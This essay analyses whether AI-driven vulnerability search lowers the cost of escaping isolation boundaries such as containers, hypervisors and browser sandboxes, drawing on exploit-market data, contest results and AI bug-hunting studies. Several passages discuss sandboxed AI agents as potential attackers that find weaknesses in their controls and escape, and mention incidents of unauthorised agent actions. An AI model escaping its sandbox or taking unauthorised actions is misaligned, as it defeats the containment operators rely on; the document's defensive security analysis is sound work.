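# Do automated attackers change the economics of breaking isolation boundaries?

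## Isolation boundaries and the human attacker they were built against

An isolation boundary is the line that code in a restricted environment, called a sandbox, must not cross. A sandbox can be a single browser process or a whole simulated computer. Code escapes when it reads, changes or runs something beyond that boundary. Engineers build sandboxes because they constantly have to run programs that nobody has vouched for and can't feasibly check every one beforehand.

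Web browsers are the most familiar case. Every site a person visits sends code to run on their machine, and the browser confines that code so that a malicious page cannot read their files. Cloud providers also depend on isolation because they rent parts of one physical machine to several customers, called tenants, who are strangers to each other and may be competitors or criminals. The newest users of isolation are people who run AI agents, language models that write and execute code with little supervision. Docker, best known for container software, now hosts sandboxes for coding agents on its own infrastructure, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026). The hosting company Vercel (2026) sells a similar product and assumes that the code inside it is "fully hostile".

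In the older cases, such as an attack on a web server, the intruder has to get some code running before there is any sandbox to escape from. An agent's operator grants that first step by design, as *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) points out. This matters for cost because the agent already has a command line and only has to get out of the sandbox.

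### What each kind of boundary still shares with the host

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) advises minimising the mechanisms that several users depend on, because every shared mechanism is a potential path between them. This rule makes sense of the whole range of sandboxes. *Cloud Security* (Wheeler, 2014) compares four ways of keeping people apart: ordinary user accounts on one computer, containers, virtual machines and physically separate machines. From each to the next, the untrusted program and the host share less code.

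The most important code is the kernel, the core of the operating system. It allocates memory, opens files and controls devices, and other programs must use it to do any of these things.

A process sandbox, like the one in a browser, removes most of a running program's permissions. The program can still compute, but to open a file it has to go through a more trusted part of the browser. It shares both that part and the machine's kernel with other programs, so a mistake in either may let it out.

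A container gives a group of programs their own view of the files, the network and each other, as if they were on a separate computer. But they still run on the host's kernel, and iximiuz Labs, a training site for engineers, warns that an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw usually gains full control of the host, however few privileges the program in the container had. Hardening can also backfire. One common measure makes the container's administrator an ordinary user on the host, but according to Edera, a company that sells a hypervisor as the alternative, this more than triples the kernel code the container can reach. Nextgov's *NSA, CISA Say Industry Should Use Attestation Technology to Secure 5G Environments* (2021) reported that American security agencies treated escape to the host as a threat that 5G network operators must address.

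gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel in between. It intercepts the requests that a program makes and answers them from a kernel of its own, which runs as an ordinary program on the host; engineers call this a user-space kernel. The hosting company Northflank places it between the plain container and the virtual machine, as a way to reduce the attack surface, meaning all the code that an attacker inside the boundary can reach. The host's kernel is still there and still shared. Untrusted code just has a much narrower way of getting at it.

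A virtual machine (VM) simulates a complete computer. Saltzer and Schroeder had already described the basic mechanism, in which hardware checks every memory address a program uses against a lower and an upper limit. Only a supervisor program can change these limits. The instruction that changes them works only when a special bit in the processor is on, and a user's program can turn that bit on only by handing control to the supervisor at a planned entry point. Isolation therefore depends on the supervisor, because if it mixes up the limits, one user's VM can access another's memory.

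Today's supervisor is the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart from the host and from each other. Each virtual machine, or guest, has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel controls only that guest. The guest and the host still share the physical hardware, the hypervisor, and any software that imitates disks, network cards and screens. Type 1 hypervisors run directly on the hardware, and type 2 hypervisors run on top of an ordinary operating system. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) states in a security standard that type 1 gives more assurance because there is no host operating system to attack. iximiuz Labs counters, in effect, that type 1 products can be penetrated too.

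A microVM is a virtual machine with most features removed, which leaves less code to attack. The main example is Amazon's Firecracker. Vercel runs each customer's sandbox in a container inside its own Firecracker microVM, but it counts only the microVM as a boundary, so its bounty programme pays nothing for an escape from the container into the guest. Firecracker microVMs on the same host still share some kernel code, because they rely on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Recent flaws in KVM exposed such hosts to escapes, according to iximiuz Labs, whose own service uses Firecracker.

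Organisations with the most to lose generally use stronger isolation. Marchand and colleagues observe that the largest providers typically rely on microVMs or gVisor, while much of the open-source software for running agents uses standard Docker containers for speed and compatibility. So an agent on a developer's laptop often runs behind a weaker boundary than an unknown customer's code in a data centre.

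The usual evidence for this ranking includes a count of known exploits. According to *Container Security through Segregation* (2018), conservative specialists preferred to keep different environments on separate clusters of machines because known exploits for the Linux kernel far outnumbered those for hypervisors. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rises with the number of people looking for flaws as well as the number of flaws, and many more people have had access to a Linux kernel than to a commercial hypervisor. The argument from shared code is better, but it is also a rule of thumb, since a tightly configured container may expose less than a virtual machine with every optional device switched on.

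Vendors also decide for themselves what counts as a boundary. Aqua Security's *Container Isolation* uses the definition in Microsoft's criteria for choosing which flaws to address: a security boundary separates the code and data of different security domains. Calling something a boundary in this sense is partly a promise to fix the flaws in it. According to Microsoft guidance cited in *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (2022), Windows containers that share the host's kernel do not qualify.

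### Flaws, exploits and chains

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that "no one knows how to build a system without flaws", and that is still true of anything the size of the Linux kernel. A flaw is a mistake in design, code or configuration that permits something the designers meant to forbid. An exploit is a working program that uses one or more flaws to do the forbidden thing. Turning a flaw into an exploit can take a lot of work, because many flaws let an attacker crash a program but do nothing else.

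An attacker often needs a chain of exploits, each of which makes the next possible, because one flaw is not enough. Against a browser, one flaw might give the attacker control of the confined process, and another might then give access to the rest of the machine. The chain is of very little use if any of its exploits is missing.

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so an attacker has to find something that the software's makers missed. An n-day is a flaw that is publicly known or already fixed, but still present on machines that their owners have not updated (the *n* stands for the number of days since the flaw became public). An attacker using an n-day can skip the search and start from a published description or from the fix itself.

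Marchand and colleagues built a benchmark of 18 container escapes, each based on a documented class of flaw with a known exploit. They left out zero-days because these are open-ended and keep changing, and a fixed set of tasks gives a cleaner measurement. That is a sensible choice, but it means that a high score shows skill at recognising and using known kinds of weakness, and is much less informative about the cost of discovering new ones.

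### The work factor

If every boundary has flaws, its strength is a matter of degree. Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed a measure from analysts of physical security. They compare the work factor, which is the cost of getting around a protection, with the resources of a potential attacker. Safes are rated on the same principle, by how many minutes they should hold out against someone with tools.

Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone typing each one at a terminal, at five seconds a try, would need about 26 days of nonstop work to try them all, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought one might consider this adequate. A large computer that tries a million passwords a second finishes in under half a second, so the password's strength depends on how fast the attacker can guess.

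Saltzer and Schroeder had doubts about applying the principle to computers and listed it as one of two that apply "only imperfectly". The effort needed to guess a password is unusually easy to calculate, because both the effort per try and the number of tries are known. Many other protections allow no such calculation, because a systematic attack on them may be logically impossible. For example, guessing can't get a program past a memory limit that the hardware enforces correctly. The attacker has to wait for the hardware to fail or search for an error in the implementation. Saltzer and Schroeder judged that reliable estimates of such a wait or search "are very difficult to make".

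An escape from a modern sandbox is mostly a search of that second sort. Nobody can yet calculate the length of such a search from first principles, so people estimate how long a skilled human would need. Marchand and colleagues grade their 18 tasks from 1 to 5 by the estimated solving time of a security professional with experience of container escapes, and tasks in the two easiest grades are estimated to take under half an hour. One expert assigned the grades and two others rated the tasks independently. Their agreement was high, at 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Specialists therefore seem to share a fairly stable sense of what is hard for specialists, but their agreement doesn't show whether the same scale fits a different kind of attacker.

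### What practice assumes about attackers

Human time works as a proxy only if attackers have certain human limits. Designers rarely state these limits, but defenders' behavior suggests six of them.

1. Experts are few. Saltzer and Schroeder already allowed that for some applications "a lack of knowledge about computers" might be protection enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reserves its expert level for tasks that call for over a decade of human experience, by the account of Marchand and colleagues, several of whom work there. If hardly anyone can break a hypervisor, most owners of one will never meet such a person.

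2. Attention is limited. A researcher who spends the spring on one hypervisor is not reading another. Products that nobody has picked have a clean record, and from outside a clean record is hard to tell from strength.

3. Dull work deters. No single step of typing in half a million passwords is difficult. A lot of flaw-hunting is similar: rebuilding a test machine, rereading the same file, repeating a failed attempt with one small change. People get bored and stop.

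4. Obscure code goes unread. Saltzer and Schroeder argued against relying on secrecy, partly because an open design lets many reviewers examine it. Letting them is no guarantee that they will. Errors in protection code also do not show up in normal use, which is why the same paper calls for line-by-line inspection, and a rarely used feature may wait a very long time for someone willing to do that.

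5. Exploits take weeks. Administrators who schedule their updates for the end of the month are counting on an interval between the news of a flaw and a program that uses it.

6. Attackers save a costly escape for valuable targets. Each use risks discovery, and discovery brings a fix that makes the exploit worthless on any machine that gets it. An ordinary company can therefore hope that it isn't worth the expense. Saltzer and Schroeder compared cost with the attacker's resources; this assumption adds the value of the target, and Vercel's offer of up to $50,000 for a single report gives some idea of the sums involved.

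The evidence for these assumptions is uneven. The prices buyers pay provide some evidence of scarcity and value, but there is hardly any evidence of boredom, which defenders mostly assume from experience. The assumptions also depend on each other. Obscure code goes unread largely because the few people able to read it have better things to do, so cheaper expertise would weaken several assumptions at once.

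Official advice relies on the same work-factor reasoning. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim recommendations for organisations that run AI agents, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had authorised. According to Turner's summary, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency recommends that agents always run inside a sandbox. It also proposes four levels of isolation for the computer they run on, from sharing it with other work without isolation to using dedicated hardware. Containers and hypervisors are software boundaries on shared machines, so they belong somewhere between those two. The NCSC also recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that each is configured properly. Higher levels and extra layers should take an attacker more effort to break, but the scale does not quantify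 how much more.

The same advice warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them and escape, as Mascellino (2026) also reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. This warning fits less well with the older assumption of a human attacker, because the attacker can be the agent inside the sandbox. In November, Australia's signals agency followed with *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for those who test agents' hacking ability, sometimes with the model's own safeguards switched off. That guidance also treats the sandboxed agent as a possible attacker.

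Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security firm Trail of Bits as saying that an off-the-shelf virtual machine no longer contains an agent with strong hacking skills, because there is too much attack surface. In November, the NCSC raised concerns in *Cyber chief* about AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses that have survived because nobody got round to them. Which of the six assumptions fail when the attacker is software that its owner can copy, leave running and speed up?

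## What an escape costs, and what people have been paid for one

Software can weaken those assumptions only by making some part of an escape cheaper, and the parts differ widely. For example, an agent that reads code quickly is little help to a team whose main difficulty is getting a machine to test on. Companies announce what they will pay for an escape, but the people who produce escapes seldom publish what they spent.

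### The bill for one working escape

Suppose a team wants to break out of a particular hypervisor. It has to find a flaw, then confirm that the flaw is real and that code inside a guest can reach it. Next it needs an exploit that works nearly every time, because a failed attempt may crash the host and alert its owner. It also needs its own copy of the target to practise on. Many leads come to nothing, and the team pays for those too. Even a finished exploit becomes worthless if the vendor fixes the flaw, and customers install the fix, before the team has used it. So the sum is:

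**cost of one working escape = total spending ÷ number of escapes that still work when the team needs them**

The cost per escape is the team's total spending, including what it spent on failed attempts, divided by the number of escapes. A fix doesn't add to that spending, but it reduces the number of escapes by one, so the cost per escape rises.

| Item | Is it human labour? |
|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Almost entirely, for a human team |
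| Confirming it | Yes |
| Turning it into a reliable exploit | Yes |
| Failed attempts | Yes: the same work, with no escape at the end |
| Access to a test target | Partly: hardware and licences cost money, and setting them up takes time |
| A fix before use | No: it lowers the number of working escapes |

Suppose three researchers cost their employer $200,000 each for a year, and their machines and licences cost $30,000. They finish two exploits, but the vendor fixes one of the flaws in the meantime. The one working escape has then cost $630,000. If one researcher wrote that exploit in a month, the month's salary accounts for only about $17,000 of the total.

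If software did all the labour at a tenth of the price, the total cost would fall to $90,000, a third of it for machines and licences. Further cuts in the price of labour would matter less and less, but the chance of a fix would matter as much as before.

### What human exploit writers needed

The best human baseline comes from RAND, an American research institute. Its report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) studies the records of a private group that finds zero-days and keeps them. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The report calls the group BUSBY and describes it as a proxy for a nation-state.

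Once the group had a usable flaw, it took a median of 22 days to write the exploit, and over 70% of exploits took a month or less. This reasonably supports the old assumption that exploits take weeks. At the hypothetical salary above, 22 days of work cost about $12,000, but that excludes the time spent finding the flaw. Even this study of the trade reports times but no costs, and Ablon lists the cost of developing an exploit among the questions that need more research.

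The flaws took an average of 6.9 years to become public. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and another quarter took more than 9.5. An exploit that lasts longer costs less per use, because its owner can spread the original spending over more targets.

A collision happens when two parties independently find the same flaw. To measure how often that occurs, Ablon checked at the end of each fixed interval how much of the group's stock of secret flaws outsiders had found and disclosed. She then removed those flaws, let the stock grow again and repeated the check. The median share disclosed was 0.87% for 90-day intervals and 5.7% for one-year intervals. The share was 40% when she treated the whole 14 years as a single interval.

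The yearly figure suits a large stockpile better than a single new exploit. If a quarter of flaws are gone within 1.51 years, the risk is roughly 17% a year, three times the yearly figure. The gap is probably partly because a few bad years barely change a median. Both figures also leave out rivals who found the same flaw and kept it secret, and Ablon calls the overlap between such groups a big unknown.

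She cautions that the results apply only to similar collections of flaws. The data fit escapes only loosely. Microsoft's products account for 55 of the 207 exploits and Linux for 39, and the classes are local, client-side and remote, with none for escapes. She remarks that hypervisors and virtual machines are not necessarily a viable defence, but gives no figure. A separate study by RAND found average life spans of about three years (1,115 days for flaws in business IT infrastructure and 1,078 days for other IT infrastructure). That is less than half of BUSBY's average, so the estimate depends heavily on whose flaws are counted.

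The baseline is also old. Epoch AI, a research group, counted about 1,500 serious flaws reported by 21 organisations in June 2026, more than three and a half times the previous monthly record (The Decoder, *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*, 2026). With so many flaws being found, a secret one is probably less likely to stay secret than it was in 2016. How much less likely depends on whether the new searchers are looking at the same code as the attacker, which an industry-wide total doesn't show.

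### What buyers offer

Google's standing programme, kvmCTF, pays $250,000 for a full escape from KVM, the Linux kernel's virtual-machine code, using a zero-day (Google, 2024). It also pays for partial results, including $100,000 for changing any part of memory and $50,000 for reading any part of it. With more restricted access, changing memory earns $50,000 and reading it earns $10,000. Denial of service, which makes the host unavailable, earns $20,000.

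An attacker who can only crash the host gets 8% of the top reward. That fits the earlier point that many flaws allow only a crash, although Google set these amounts by severity, not by hours of work. SecurityWeek reported that Google first planned to pay at most $99,999 for a full escape, then opened the programme at two and a half times that. Google raised the amount before the programme started, so the increase can't have been a response to escapes that researchers submitted to it.

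Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, and their prices are harder to find. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) reproduces passages from RAND's study that give some. Most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for as much as $300,000. On the black market, an exploit for Flash, a browser add-on of the time, sold for $30,000 to $50,000. Complete chains against an iPhone rarely reached $1 million. One research firm told RAND that it charged three to five times the public list prices of Zerodium, a well-known broker.

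None of these figures is a price for a hypervisor escape, and all of them are about ten years old, but they show that an exploit's price can far exceed the cost of the labour behind it. Writing an exploit cost $12,000, compared with a sale price of $50,000 or more. The search for vulnerabilities and the failed attempts must account for some of the difference, but RAND concluded that most of the price came from factors other than labour, including the exploit's value to the buyer and short supply.

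### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

The fullest recent set of prices comes from Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack fully updated products in front of judges. The Zero Day Initiative, a bounty programme owned by the security company Trend Micro, runs it. Under the contest rules, a virtual machine escape has to start inside the guest and run code on the host or in the hypervisor. Contestants get three tries of ten minutes each. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that contestants earned $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days in Berlin from 14 to 16 May.

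Much of that money was paid for attacks on AI tools, office servers and other software that is not an isolation boundary. The results for the hypervisors, containers and browser sandboxes are below.

| Boundary | Prize for a first escape | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Hyper-V | $250,000 | No entry |
| VMware ESXi | $150,000, plus $50,000 for reaching another tenant | Two entries: one won $200,000, one ran out of time |
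| Microsoft Edge sandbox | $175,000 | One entry, which won |
| Google Chrome sandbox | $175,000 | No entry |
| Apple Safari sandbox | $125,000 | No entry for a full escape |
| Mozilla Firefox sandbox | $100,000 | No entry for a full escape |
| Firecracker | $100,000 | No entry |
| containerd and Docker Engine | $60,000 each | No entry |
| KVM | $50,000, plus $50,000 for reaching another tenant | No entry |
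| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | $50,000 | Three entries: two won, one ran out of time |

ESXi is VMware's hypervisor for data centres, and Nguyen Hoang Thach of STARLabs SG wrote the winning entry against it. His program got out of one virtual machine and then ran code in another on the same host, which is what a cloud provider's tenants fear most. Orange Tsai of DEVCORE chained four flaws for the Edge escape, according to Childs's record of the first day. NVIDIA's toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors. The results Childs posted a day later show that the second team to break it got $25,000, half of what the first team got. These four escapes earned $450,000, about a third of the contest's total.

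The browser prize for taking over Chrome's confined process was $75,000, or $175,000 if the attacker also escaped the sandbox, so the organiser valued the escape at $100,000. By the same calculation, it valued escapes from the Safari and Firefox sandboxes at $50,000 each.

Nobody collected the $250,000 prize for Hyper-V or attempted it on stage. Childs's full schedule has 49 entries, and none targets Hyper-V, KVM, Firecracker, containerd or Docker. This does not prove that their boundaries are strong, because the organiser turned researchers away before the contest and may have refused an entry against one of these products.

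The contest also gives rough figures for two parts of the cost that hardly anyone measures, failed exploits and flaws that someone else has already found. Contestants withdrew five of the 49 entries, and eight of the remaining 44 failed within the time limit, even though skilled people had believed those exploits were finished. Of the 36 entries that worked, ten used at least one flaw already known to the vendor or an earlier contestant. That share is far higher than Ablon's 90-day loss of 0.87%, but the two figures measure different things, because a contest draws many researchers to the same few products at the same moment, and the judges also count flaws that a vendor knows of and has not yet disclosed. All four teams that attacked Anthropic's Claude Code, a popular coding agent, used a known flaw, while none of the four escapes from ESXi, Edge and the NVIDIA toolkit did. Four escapes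 are too few to prove anything, but the result is what one would expect if fewer people were searching for flaws in those products.

An exploit that wins also stops being useful, though not immediately. VMware (2026) confirmed the ESXi exploit the day it won and released a fix 74 days later, on 29 July.

### The flood of submissions, and AI's part in it

Submissions to the Zero Day Initiative rose 450% in a year, according to Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026). This figure covers the whole bounty programme, which buys flaws all year, not just the Pwn2Own contest. Mashable had reported a similar rise of 490% for April alone, in an article that also appears as Creative Collaboration's *AI has led to a zero-day bug discovery crisis* (2026).

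In the last 72 hours before registration for the contest closed, the organiser received close to 100 entries, far more than could be attempted live in three days. For the first time in 19 years, it turned away researchers who had working exploits. By one unverified count, it rejected more than 150 researchers. The same source says the organiser refused all 86 flaws that one group had in products including Docker.

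At least one rejected entry was a real escape. A researcher known as ggwhyp had a full chain against Firefox on Windows, from a web page to the operating system. After the rejection, ggwhyp reported it to Mozilla, which confirmed the flaws and shipped a fix in the week of the contest. Childs told Security Point Break that the fix then broke other Firefox entries. A stranger's report had made those entrants' work worthless a few days before they could use it.

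Childs attributes the extra entries to AI, which people use both to find flaws and to write the documents that registration requires. The second use makes the rise in entries weaker evidence that flaws have become cheaper to find, because someone who had already found a flaw but was put off by writing the documents in English can now file it in an afternoon. The count also includes bad reports. The organiser filters them with its own AI agents, and Childs says an analyst now looks at 20 cases instead of 1,000. He rejects the idea that more volume means lower quality, and the Firefox chain supports him.

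Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) comes closest to showing what contestants did with AI. Its writer attended some of the private sessions in which winners explain the flaws they found, and asked them about their use of AI. Every team in those sessions had used a language model at some point. Nearly all used one for the report that must accompany an exploit, many used a coding agent for the initial search for flaws, and some used AI mainly to develop the exploit. Nobody mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model with a reputation for finding flaws, which was available only to selected partners at the time.

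All the teams also complained of false positives, meaning reported flaws that turned out not to exist. AI made the search cheaper but produced more leads, which a person still had to check. The writer thinks speed matters more than accuracy, since ordinary flaw-hunting also has many dead ends. That is plausible as long as checking a lead is much cheaper than finding one, but checking a lead against a hypervisor may take a test machine and a day's work.

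These sessions covered some of the AI products on the target list. They are good evidence about flaws in coding agents and model servers, but they don't show whether AI helped with the ESXi or Edge escape. The organiser's results and VMware's account contain no information about this either.

### Why a prize is not a cost

Five teams broke Windows 11 at the Berlin contest, each using different flaws. They earned $30,000, $15,000, $15,000, $7,500 and $7,500. Later rounds pay less and a random draw set the order, so the differences in prize money do not reflect how hard each team had worked. ggwhyp's chain would have qualified for a $100,000 prize but won nothing because the contest schedule had no room for it.

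Buyers also offer different amounts for an escape from the same software. Pwn2Own offered $50,000 for an escape from KVM, and Google offered $250,000. The terms differ, since Google accepts only flaws in the kernel's own KVM code, but much of the gap is probably because Google relies on KVM and wants to hear about its flaws first. The researcher's cost of developing an escape doesn't depend on who buys it.

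A prize sets a rough ceiling on what its entrants expected to spend. A team that gives itself an even chance at $200,000 would expect to lose money if it spent more than $100,000 on the attempt. Some teams may still spend more, because researchers also compete for reputation, and many draw a salary from a security firm that treats the contest as advertising. A lack of entrants doesn't show that an escape costs more than the prize, because a broker may pay better or the researchers who could do it may be busy.

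Prizes also change for reasons unrelated to attackers. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) attributes a higher Firecracker reward to an agreement by Amazon, Firecracker's maker, to co-sponsor the event. WhatsApp is a clearer example. In 2025 the Zero Day Initiative advertised $1 million for a WhatsApp attack that needs no action from the victim. No contestant demonstrated a working one, as *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) acknowledges, and the 2026 prize was $300,000. The 70% drop in the prize is therefore not evidence that the attack became cheaper.

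### What cheaper escapes would look like

Detecting a fall in the cost of producing escapes requires both the price paid and the number sold, for the same target under the same rules. If Google cut its KVM reward to $50,000 and still received as many full escapes, they would almost certainly have become cheaper to produce. The same would be true if a reward stayed the same while the number of distinct working escapes rose every year. A falling price with no sellers shows only that the buyer has lost interest. A rising price is ambiguous, because demand can rise while costs fall.

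By this test, the contest results are unremarkable so far. The basic ESXi prize was also $150,000 in 2025, and Hyper-V's was $250,000, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category*. With the ESXi prize unchanged, the 2025 contest produced the first ESXi exploits in its history, and the 2026 contest produced one. These results don't show a surge in hypervisor escapes, although a contest that turns people away is a poor way to detect one.

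Contestants' average earnings per zero-day fell from about $38,500 in 2025, when they earned $1,078,750 for 28, to about $27,600 in 2026, but a change in the mix of targets could account for the whole drop. The 2026 contest added many AI products with small prizes, and several teams attacked the same ones for reduced pay in later rounds.

Bounty programmes changed considerably in the second half of 2026, mostly because of the volume of reports. In July, GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In September, Intel, which had paid up to $100,000 for a critical flaw, stopped paying for reports altogether (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости*). In October, Google temporarily stopped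 taking reports of product flaws in its open-source programme and complained that many of the automated ones were invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). OpenAI, by contrast, raised its top payment to $172,000 for exceptional findings in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

None of these changes is about escapes in particular. The closures show that reports have become cheaper to produce, but they are poor evidence that real flaws have become cheaper to find. A company that receives a thousand invalid reports has a reason to close its program even if a valid one costs as much to produce as it did in 2020. OpenAI's increase could also reflect a glut of ordinary reports, with the company paying extra for the rare good one, or it could reflect that the company had more to protect. Offers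 aimed at sandboxes, such as Vercel's $50,000, are too new to show a trend.

The Zero Day Initiative, which runs Pwn2Own, reacted most clearly to the glut of working attacks. For the October contest in Ireland, it capped entries at 80 and admitted only researchers who had already earned $15,000 from its programme, with up to ten exceptions. The target list had no hypervisors, containers or browsers, but it kept two coding agents, and entries against them must act outside the agent's sandbox. Eight of the nine attempts on those two agents in Berlin had worked. The supply of working attacks had plainly gone up, but the prize for each agent stayed at $40,000, and researchers had to do more to win it because the new rules excluded several easier kinds of attack.

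## Searching many places at once

One likely reason for the glut of working attacks is that people can now search far more code at the same time. To cover twice as much code, a human team needs twice as many experts, while a team with a capable model only has to pay for more computing. It can start a thousand copies of the model in one evening, each on a different part of the code, including parts that no specialist ever had time to read. Two of the six old assumptions, that attention is limited and that obscure code goes unread, hold only while nobody can search this way.

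### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let one attempt cost *c* and have a probability *p* of finding a usable flaw. It fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each attempt has a probability p of success, and p is 1%, then 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 attempts have a 95% chance. A success takes 1/p attempts on average, so if each attempt costs c, the expected cost of a success is c/p. At $20 an attempt, that comes to $2,000.

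Running attempts in parallel saves time but doesn't lower c/p. It can even raise the total cost slightly, because a team that makes the attempts one at a time can stop at the first success. A hundred week-long attempts would take one person almost two years, with a 37% chance that they all fail, and few people would start. A hundred copies of a model can make the same number of attempts in the time one attempt takes.

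Automated search saves money because each attempt costs little. A week of the hypothetical researcher's time, at $200,000 a year, costs about $3,800. If a week spent on a neglected part of a hypervisor has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, each flaw there costs $380,000 on average, and a sensible team won't search for it. If a $20 automated run has the same 1% chance, each flaw costs $2,000 on average, and the search is worthwhile for anyone who values a flaw at more than that. This comparison assumes that a $20 run is as likely to succeed as an expert's week, and there is very little evidence on whether that is true for hypervisors.

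### Copies of one model fail together

The formula for the chance of success also assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model are not. The copies have the same training, so they tend to overlook the same things. Randomness makes each run a little different, but it doesn't add knowledge that the model lacks.

For example, a model might have a 10% chance per run against one product in ten and no chance against the other nine. Its average is 1% per run. The formula gives a 63% chance of breaking a randomly chosen product in 100 runs, but the true figure is 10%, and it would still be 10% after a million runs. A team that spends $2,000 on each product, for 100 runs at $20 each, breaks one product in ten, so it spends $20,000 per product broken, which is ten times c/p.

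If p varies between targets, putting the average p into the formula always overstates the chance of success, because extra runs against an easy target mostly repeat a success the team already has.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the results of a wide search depend heavily on the model. They ran three Anthropic models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5. The older two, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached grade 3 only once. Mythos Preview reached grade 5, complete control of the program, on ten fully updated targets. More runs of the older models might have added some crashes, but one grade 3 result in roughly 7,000 runs each suggests that their p for a grade 5 was close to zero, in which case running even many more copies would hardly have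 helped.

A team can search much more code by giving each copy of a model a different file, although the copies still miss the same kinds of flaws. Carlini and colleagues did this partly to avoid finding one flaw hundreds of times. The model first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain something interesting, and the copies started with the highest-rated files.

### What the OpenBSD search cost

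The same team published the clearest figures for a search of this kind. It ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50. The runs also produced several dozen other findings.

The relevant cost is the full $20,000, because nobody knew beforehand which of the thousand runs would be the successful $50 one. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. In the terms used above, c was less than $20 on average and p was about one in a thousand, so c/p was about $20,000.

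One success is too few to estimate p precisely. If the runs are treated as identical and independent, one success in a thousand is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an expected cost per success anywhere from about $3,600 to $790,000. The estimate also depends on what counts as a success. Dividing the total cost by all the findings gives around $500 each, but the other findings were less serious.

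The OpenBSD flaw lets an outsider crash a machine, but it doesn't let code escape a sandbox. So the $20,000 covers finding a flaw and part of confirming it, but not turning a flaw into an escape. It also leaves out the salaries of the people who built the system and the fees of the contractors who checked its reports. Much the same applies to FFmpeg, a video-handling library, where several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe would be hard to exploit at all.

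These searches are still good evidence about coverage. The thousand OpenBSD runs cost $20,000, about as much as five weeks of the hypothetical researcher's time, and found a flaw that human reviewers had missed for 27 years. But we don't know how many hours experts spent on that code over those years, so we can't compare the cost of the runs with the cost of the human work.

### DARPA's contest between machines

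A contest with a fixed budget and a known number of flaws gives firmer numbers. The largest so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the final of August 2025, which seven of the original 42 teams reached. Each finalist's system had to run for about 143 hours without human help, with a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

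The systems searched 53 challenges made from real open-source programs in C and Java, such as the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted most of the flaws by hand, writing new versions of old flaws so that a model could not rely on a memorised answer. To prove it had found a flaw, a system submitted an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. This proof earned up to two points and a fix that left the program working earned up to six, with fewer points for later submissions.

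According to the organiser's totals in Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the seven finalist systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and repaired 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted flaws instead of 70, probably because they leave out five challenges that the organisers did not score.

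The finalists spent $359,000, only $82,000 of it on language models. Carney puts the cost at about $152 per successful task, but a task could be finding a flaw, fixing it, judging someone else's report or linking these together. Dividing the total by the 72 flaws found gives about $5,000 per flaw, roughly 33 times as much. This rough figure is too high for one efficient searcher, because seven teams paid to find many of the same flaws and the total includes repairs, but it leaves out two years of engineering.

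The totals alone don't show how much of the success was due to AI. Zhang and colleagues tested the planted flaws with an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of varied inputs to software and detects crashes. Under laboratory conditions, it found 34 of the 63 flaws without any language model. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java, so language models could add much more in Java.

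Reliability mattered as much as skill. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, and it built most of its lead after the second- and third-place systems had stopped working partway through. A single fault can end all of a system's attempts at once, which is another reason not to treat them as independent. Some teams tried to make their attempts more independent. Team Atlanta combined several separate methods of finding flaws, and the fourth-place team ran 23 different strategies side by side.

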